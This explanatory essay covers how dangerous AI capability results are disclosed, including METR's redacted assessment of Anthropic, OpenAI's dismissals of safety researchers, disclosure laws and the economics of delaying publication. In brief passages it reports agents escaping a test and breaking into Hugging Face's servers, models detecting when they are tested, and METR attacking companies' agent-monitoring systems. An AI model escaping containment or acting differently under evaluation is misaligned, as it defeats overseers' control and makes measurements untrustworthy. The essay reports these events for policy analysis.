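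### A survey of 47 specialists

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay researchers to better measure what language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits outweighed that harm.

She was worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to go ahead. If ten funders are considering a harmful project, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is about 65 per cent. Publishing has the same problem, because a single laboratory can make a result public.

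Cotra therefore asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Thirty replied: 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, one leaned negative and none chose the plainly negative option. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea immediately and 11 feeling torn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four who had no idea. He agreed that people needed to see what AI could do, but he thought evaluations might miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. He also knew of no workable plan for responding when an evaluation found something dangerous. He expected developers either to train their models until the warning signs disappeared, or to realise that they were in deep trouble and slow down. He would have preferred to put the effort into hard limits on capabilities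 straight away.

Habryka leaned positive, but his view depended on what the money would fund. A $5 million project to train advanced models on many game environments seemed bad to him because it would create new capabilities in order to measure them. He thought projects that adjusted existing models for less than about $1 million were probably good.

One critic argued that someone independent should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in this small field, she chose the respondents herself, and the survey wasn't anonymous. Her email told respondents that she wanted to launch the programme and thought it was worth the harm. Anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason not to call the programme a mistake. Cotra disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and his evaluations team could not apply for the money.

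Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53 per cent) would still have been in favour. But the majority might reflect pressure to agree or the choice of people surveyed. The survey is good evidence that few senior people in the field were prepared to tell a major funder to stop.

It also asked about measuring capabilities in general. One respondent was even more confident about dangerous capability evaluations, because these focus on safety, are easier to interpret and do less to help developers improve their products.

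### What Anthropic held back in 2022

The year before this debate, Anthropic had acted on the worry about acceleration. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company rarely published capabilities research and tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Anthropic used the first version of Claude for safety research instead of launching it, and began offering Claude to customers in 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

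Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner analysed this choice in *Decoding Intentions*, a report that CSET published in October 2023. They were interested in costly signals, which are statements or actions that make the sender pay a price for failing to keep a promise or carry out a threat. They described four ways to do this:

- tying one's hands with a public commitment;
- sinking costs at the start, for example in testing facilities;
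- accepting costs that fall due later, which they called installment costs;
- paying a cost up front that later events may reduce, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

They put Anthropic's delay in the third group because the company gave up future revenue it could not recover, which they thought made its safety promises more believable. They contrasted the delay with the long account of GPT-4's dangers that OpenAI published in March 2023. Researchers liked that document, but the rush that followed ChatGPT overshadowed it as evidence of OpenAI's caution. As part of that rush, Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

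Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out. By her account in Fortune (2024), the report infuriated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who lied to other directors to try to get her removed. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

Anthropic's delay was a weak signal because few outsiders knew about it until the company explained it. It also did little to slow down AI, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 anyway. One critic saw only about a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about Claude. Another, in the 2023 forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, feared that the rivalry between the two companies was speeding up both progress and hype. Anthropic delayed its product but was still building models near the frontier, which is what Bostrom's military example would lead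 us to worry about.

In 2022 the company held back both the product and the demonstration, but its position has since changed considerably. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors carried on. Two months later it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale but published a 244-page account of the model, according to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

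### Is secrecy itself unsafe?

By 2025 some people who had worried about acceleration were more worried about secrecy, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind *AI 2027*. He had once thought that announcing milestones on the way to human-level AI would make rivals race harder, but he now thought they would race about as hard as they could regardless. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American laboratories were doing even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

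Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their most important internal measurements and let employees talk about how the company was using its own models. He also wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to have closely monitored access to models that companies were still using only internally.

A critic replied that this would help other American companies and the makers of open models, which can't spy as well as a government. Outsiders would learn which research directions were working, and competitors could use the results to raise money. Competitors with access to the model could also train their own systems on its output. If the most careful companies also have the tightest security, a general rule of openness could take away their lead.

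One answer was that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already. But without official figures, a politician can dismiss the same information as hype. Requiring every company to publish would also have different effects from one company choosing to publish alone. Kokotajlo's critic accepted that openness would probably lead companies to spend more on safety, but saw a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would have the opposite effect.

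Much of this disagreement depends on how well AI companies can keep secrets. Security researchers obtained many of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets in September 2026, so a determined government could presumably do the same. If rivals can steal the information, secrecy mainly keeps it from people who won't steal it, including legislators, academics and the public. But secrecy may still slow smaller companies, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting much of METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

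Policy researchers have increasingly favored openness about what happens inside AI companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that frontier developers publish information on trends and risks in automating AI research. According to CSET, Toner argued in an article that oversight must extend beyond pre-release tests to the AI systems that companies use internally. A system that speeds up its developer's research can be dangerous before it has any customers, when outsiders have no product to alert them.

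### Investors and METR's chart

By 2026, evaluators' best-known result was METR's chart of general AI progress, rather than a finding about one danger. METR pays skilled programmers to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's time horizon. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and lately every three to four.

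Two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's figures in *2026*, published that January, and called the performance of agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". Extending the trend, they projected that agents could do a human expert's full day of work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. *Measuring is not enough anymore* recounts that two months before *2026* came out, an OpenAI employee joked that METR's chart was holding up the world's stock markets.

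The chart can't support forecasts as long as Sequoia's. METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR also thinks there is a good argument that the trend will eventually speed up. Another critique, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Sequoia also wrote that agents would complete these tasks "reliably", but the chart shows the length of tasks that agents complete half the time.

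*Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who had built one of METR's tasks, concludes that the chart probably increases the risk from AI. The essay argues that investors and AI companies benefit more from it than the public does, since ordinary users already have a fair idea of what AI can do. It compares the chart to Moore's law, which chip makers treated as a schedule they had to keep. It acknowledges that governments also seem to learn from the chart and may represent their citizens better than companies do, but the author is now less proud of having worked on such measurements.

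In a reply to *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a reader objected that METR published the chart only in March 2025, after companies had already developed the models that established the trend. The timing of investment supports this objection, since Alphabet and Amazon had announced large spending increases for 2025 the month before. Sequoia was also already a major investor in AI and could have found other evidence for its argument. Investors have certainly used the chart to justify spending, but there is little evidence of how much less they would have spent without it. *How to game the METR plot* suspects that the chart influenced large investments, but admits to having no firsthand knowledge of what happened in the boardrooms.

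The chart has had another side effect that people had anticipated. In 2023, a reader of Christiano's argument worried that companies would compete for the best score on his team's tests. At the time, the team published only how many of the agents it tested had completed each task, which made models harder to compare. METR's chart names each model, and The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores".

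### How Christiano's other premises have fared

Christiano was right that published results mostly inform outsiders, but he paid too little attention to investors, many of whom are outsiders too. These investors have more money than the specialists and know less about what the technology can do, so a simple chart can affect them more. This weakens his claim that the people pushing AI forward would be the least sensitive to new information.

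Early investment does not appear to have used up later gains either. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest nearly five times as much in 2026 as in 2022. Spending might have grown even faster from a lower base if the boom had started later, so these figures don't prove Christiano wrong. But much of the money now pays for new data centres and power supplies, and large chip orders encourage manufacturers to expand. Christiano himself expected r to be negative for similar kinds of progress.

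Both sides were partly right about agents. Sequoia reports that developers have made them work for longer both by using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Habryka expected, and by building better software around the models, as Christiano expected. His example of a dangerous mistake has also become a real problem. The Star reports that the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic can sometimes detect when someone is testing them, which makes their abilities harder to measure.

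His claim about policy has held up best. Eight weeks after Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, an administration that had dismissed such warnings signed an order to review similar models, though officials might have acted on Anthropic's private briefings alone. OpenAI introduced a model with comparable hacking abilities so soon after Anthropic's announcement that the model must already have been in development, so the announcement can't have sped up Anthropic's closest rival much.

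## How are dangerous capability results disclosed today?

AI developers publish their conclusions about how dangerous their models are, and many of their test results, but they show the underlying evidence to only a few governments and outside evaluators. Developers also largely decide who sees what. Laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure, and one in New York soon will, but these laws entitle the public mainly to summaries.

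### What each audience receives

AI companies disclose these results to the public mainly through system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a new model and describes the model's test results, known dangers and safeguards. A risk report covers a company's models as a group, including any it uses only internally, and gives an overall estimate of their risk, with the reasoning behind it.

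Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 shows how much a company may disclose. It raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, and revealed an unreleased model that Anthropic had no plans to sell. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also admitted that for eleven months its contractors' conversations had not been covered by filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, though he was assuming that it hadn't silently left out the worst.

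Governments can often test a model before its release, sometimes with reduced safeguards, but in Britain and the United States they need the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute its latest model (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times story cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that the institute still tests the world's most capable models before deployment and has a strong relationship with Anthropic (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*). He did not say that it tests all of them, so his answer does not rule out more refusals.

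Outside evaluators see evidence the public doesn't. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon chart, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. METR's *Updates* also lists exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems each company uses to monitor its AI agents. In a pilot study in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then chose which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

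Other developers can read whatever is public, and some have agreed to share more. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Competitors are much less willing to share information that would help a rival build a better model, including some evidence of danger.

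### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The clearest example of disclosure is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

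METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table, based on Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), shows how much the estimate varies with the method.

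| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The result was lower with other developers included, which METR said could be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score, which was starting to happen here.

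METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On that estimate, if the pace did double, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR did not find that AI was improving itself without people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

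Before publication, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in making these judgements. It had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

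Outsiders can partly test the headline figure by running public benchmarks on the models Anthropic has released. They have no comparable way to check the more important claim about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. For that they have to trust METR, which wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* carried a notice that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For a later report, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are reasons to trust the reporting, because readers can tell that the later report needs more caution, even though they can't see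 what is missing.

METR depends on access granted by the companies it assesses, and it acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

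In October, while the study was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised METR "employee-like access" and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, but Anthropic kept its power to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic reasoned that evaluators should see what it can't safely publish and then share their conclusions. This arrangement is sensible, but it gives the public those conclusions without the argument behind them.

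### Two versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. The public report said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

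The public sentence was not false, since "less than two" is a fair guess when the best estimate of an uncertain number is 1.9. But the true number could easily be two or more, and readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference without an evaluator who had read both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

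### A committee asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the withheld information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

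Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, arguing that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that White's answer reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with each other ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger here, because a rival can't learn anything from a document that only the committee reads. But the document might not stay confidential. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook emails from a businessman who was suing the company, and published about 250 pages of them, although a Californian court had sealed them. A company could reasonably want firmer guarantees than a promise in a letter. But White did not ask for any, or propose another body, such as the AI Security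 Institute, that could check the evidence on the committee's behalf.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn a lot from talking to employees, who need to know what they are allowed to share. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about what employees could tell evaluators.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say what information was involved.

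Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

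Some details came out two weeks later in a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*. OpenAI's security staff reportedly asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved, but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

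The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. An employee can break a rule about confidential information while doing the work he was hired to do, especially if nobody has written down what the rule covers. Disappearing messages make it harder for a company to find out what it has lost, so OpenAI had some reason to worry about them. But it hasn't published enough for anyone to judge whether the breach was serious.

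Whatever the truth, employees at OpenAI now have a reason to tell evaluators less. A written agreement specifying what staff may discuss, and through which channels, could reduce that problem. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

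New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets general duties for the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a detailed way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

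| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments | Summaries of the risks from models in internal use, normally every three months, and reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
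| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training data, and shortened safety documents where these are needed to manage the risks | The full safety framework and a full report on each model, plus reports of serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

None of these laws would clearly have required Anthropic to publish what it removed from METR's assessment. SB 53 requires a developer to state how far it involved outside evaluators, but not to release their reports. When it publishes required documents, the developer may also remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It then has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

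European officials are best placed to get this information. Companies that signed the code have promised to give the EU's AI Office their safety reports with no redactions except those required by national security law, whereas California's officials mostly receive summaries. The European Commission can also demand further documents from a developer and fine it for refusing. European officials still might not see evidence like METR's, because the reports cover the risks of particular models rather than the speed of a company's research.

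SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents when they report dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee could have more legal protection for going to the attorney general than for giving the same information to an evaluator the company had invited in.

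The American laws also have a gap for capabilities that haven't yet harmed anyone. If a developer discovers that an internal model can design a dangerous virus, the discovery alone may not count as an incident. California's officials might learn of it only from the next quarterly summary, and the public might not find out until the model goes on sale.

### Telling officials first

Two proposals from 2024 would close that gap by sending such findings to officials before the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) would divide the information by how useful it is to a competitor. Details of how a company trains its models, including upcoming training runs, would go only to the government. Test results, incidents, safeguards and evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and other developers. A developer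 would receive this information only if it contributed its own.

Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and the scheme would suit a large developer by keeping its trade secrets from competitors. But it would also have given officials far more than they received in 2024. Kolt and colleagues want the officials to be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what they learn and remain independent of the companies. Byrne's committee is independent, but it has few technical staff and can't regulate anyone. The AI Security Institute understands the evidence much better but depends on the companies' cooperation to get it. Keeping secrets is hard for evaluators too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

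The scheme's weak point is that some information belongs in both categories. Kolt and colleagues give the example of techniques for making a model behave as intended, which are safeguards but can also make the model more capable. The evidence that Anthropic removed also fits both, because an estimate of how quickly a company's algorithms are improving is a warning about risk and a clue to what works. Officials would receive it either way, but rivals and independent experts would receive it only if someone decided that it was mainly about risk. The developer would have a strong reason to argue that it wasn't.

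The other proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), suggests that anyone who finds a dangerous capability should report it to a coordinator in the US government, which would pass the report to the agencies and companies best able to prepare. If a developer found that its model could help an amateur order the ingredients of a pathogen, the coordinator could warn the health authorities and the companies that make DNA to order. Those companies could then tighten their checks on customers before the model, or a rival's equivalent, came out.

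### The comparison with software flaws

O'Brien and colleagues took their idea partly from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the fix is ready by then, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it; otherwise it publishes when the 90 days are up.

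That deadline makes the secrecy acceptable. The software maker would often prefer to keep the flaw quiet and fix it later, but it can't, because the researcher can publish without its permission. In AI, the developer usually finds the dangerous capability itself, or invites in an evaluator who has agreed to let it redact the results, so no one independent is free to publish the finding if the developer does nothing.

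A dangerous AI capability is also harder to fix than a software flaw. Once users have updated a faulty program, the details of the flaw are nearly harmless. An AI developer can add safeguards to its own model, but these don't affect weights that people have already downloaded or a competitor's model with the same ability. Defenders have to strengthen whatever the model could attack, which may take years for hospitals or power grids. A 90-day disclosure deadline would often expire before they had finished, and if the deadline were several years, the capability might become known before it passed.

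Claude Mythos Preview involved both kinds of disclosure. Software maintainers could fix each flaw the model found but could not remove its general ability to find more, so early access could give defenders only a head start. There is no equivalent of a patch for the evidence missing from METR's assessment, and White gave no date in the letter to the committee by which Anthropic might release it.

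## When does irreversibility favour waiting before disclosure?

Anthropic can still publish the evidence it removed from METR's assessment, but it could never withdraw it once it was public. This is a good reason to wait before disclosing a dangerous result, provided the developer expects to learn something that could change its decision and the delay doesn't harm defenders too much.

### The value of keeping an option open

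Economists first worked out this argument for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area if its future value is uncertain. A government that clears a forest for farmland gets the crops, but can't undo the clearing if biologists later discover that the forest held a valuable medicinal plant. If it waits, it can still clear the forest later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting for information before making an irreversible commitment. An analyst who compares only developing now with preserving forever will miss this gain.

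The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that publishing would do good worth 10, because defenders would prepare, and a 40 per cent chance that it would do harm worth 12, because attackers would copy the result. Publishing now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.

If the only alternative were permanent silence, the laboratory should publish. But suppose it can find out within six months which case it is in, and the delay costs a fifth of the benefit. It would then publish only in the good case, so waiting is worth

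0.6 × 8 = 4.8.

The quasi-option value is the difference, 3.6. If the delay destroys a share d of the benefit, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − d), which falls below 1.2 when d exceeds 0.8. So the laboratory should wait unless the delay would destroy more than 80 per cent of the benefit.

That margin is wide because the possible harm is large. If the harm were worth 2 instead of 12, publishing now would be worth 5.2, and waiting would no longer be the better choice once the delay destroyed about 13 per cent of the benefit. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine whether to wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the original article to make the same point, that irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which one then weighs against the costs as usual. The OECD also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered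 much less than accurate ordinary estimates of value. A laboratory that can only vaguely estimate the harm would probably gain more from improving that estimate than from refining the formula.

### When waiting doesn't pay

The example assumes that the laboratory will certainly learn the truth by waiting. If it learns nothing and publishes anyway, the result is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 12, or zero, so it has lost 1.2 by waiting. An intermediate case is that the laboratory follows the advice of a reviewer who is right with probability a, whether publication would do good or harm. Waiting is then worth 4.8a − 4.8(1 − a), which is more than 1.2 if a is above 62.5 per cent, so with these numbers the reviewer need only be moderately more accurate than a coin toss to justify waiting.

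Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of an offshore oil company, which may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. The need to drill in order to learn strengthens the case for some development, though not necessarily for all of it at once. Giving a few outsiders early access to a model is somewhat similar, because the developer learns how people use it while keeping most of the choice open. But a developer can learn many other things privately, such as whether a safeguard works or how long a repair will take.

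A leak or a rival may also reveal the result during the wait. Suppose the chance of this is q, and that it has the same average effect as late publication by a laboratory that has learned nothing, which is zero here. Waiting is then worth 4.8 × (1 − q), which is better than publishing now if q is below 75 per cent. But if a rival is almost certain to publish soon, the laboratory's choice affects little more than the date, so both the good and the harm it can do are smaller than they first appear.

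The most serious objection is that silence can also do irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover but allows more warming that it can't undo. Similarly, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means. Changing the encryption protects new messages but not those already copied, so the longer the owners of a weak system don't know about the weakness, the more they will eventually lose.

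Lawmakers also lose time. If a legislature passes an AI law without knowing about a dangerous capability, it may not return to the subject for years. Losses like these are part of d and could easily exceed a fifth of the benefit.

### When several groups know the same secret

The example also has only one laboratory making the decision. If several groups know the result and any of them can publish it, they face the unilateralist's curse, which Ajeya Cotra tried to avoid by surveying specialists before funding capability tests. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse the case in which every group wants to do good. Suppose five groups have the same result, which would do harm if it came out, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that at least one publishes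 is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

This can happen even if none of the groups is selfish or biased. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated what the item is worth.

The 41 per cent depends on the errors being independent. If all five groups relied on the same adviser, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one errs would stay at 10 per cent.

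Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it, two of which apply directly to groups deciding separately whether to publish the same information. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning, although this is difficult when the dispute is about whether to share information. Each group can also correct its own judgement without consulting the others. Its decision matters only if every other group has decided against publishing, so it should judge the value of publishing as if its own estimate were the most optimistic. In one version of their model, where the true value and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1, a group that is one of four should publish only if it estimates the value to be above 1, rather than above zero.

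The third remedy is for a group to defer to others even if it still disagrees with them. It might follow an existing institution or a majority vote. If it can't contact the others, it can try to guess how they would vote. In the example with five groups, the chance that a majority is wrong is less than 1 per cent. American biologists did something similar in 1974 when they suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on safety guidelines the following February.

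The same arithmetic applies when disclosure needs everyone's consent. If publication would do good, but each of five groups can veto it and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance of a mistaken veto is also 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

Deference is also a poor remedy if everyone who could speak leans towards silence. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote including outsiders might have favoured it. They admit that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues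 reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right better than those who did damage.

AI companies usually have commercial reasons to withhold evidence of dangerous capabilities, so a vote among them on disclosure would partly reflect that shared interest. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better reason to consult people outside the companies than to let the companies agree to say nothing.

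### The bird flu papers

A dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 tested this reasoning. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the few people who caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Researchers use ferrets to study how flu spreads in people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work.

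US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board could not block publication, but in December it unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted people to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which had been uncertain, without telling them how to make it so. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared the details would lead more laboratories to work on such viruses and make an accidental release more likely.

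Three months later, the board changed its mind after reading revised versions, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's with some clarifications. Most members now thought neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal to ferrets and able to spread between them through the air. New data from the field also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would still help someone misuse the research soon, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit much from it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

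Waiting partly succeeded here. The delay lasted only months, and the board learned enough from the researchers' clarifications and from unpublished data to change most of its members' minds. Nobody had to publish the method to find out how dangerous it was.

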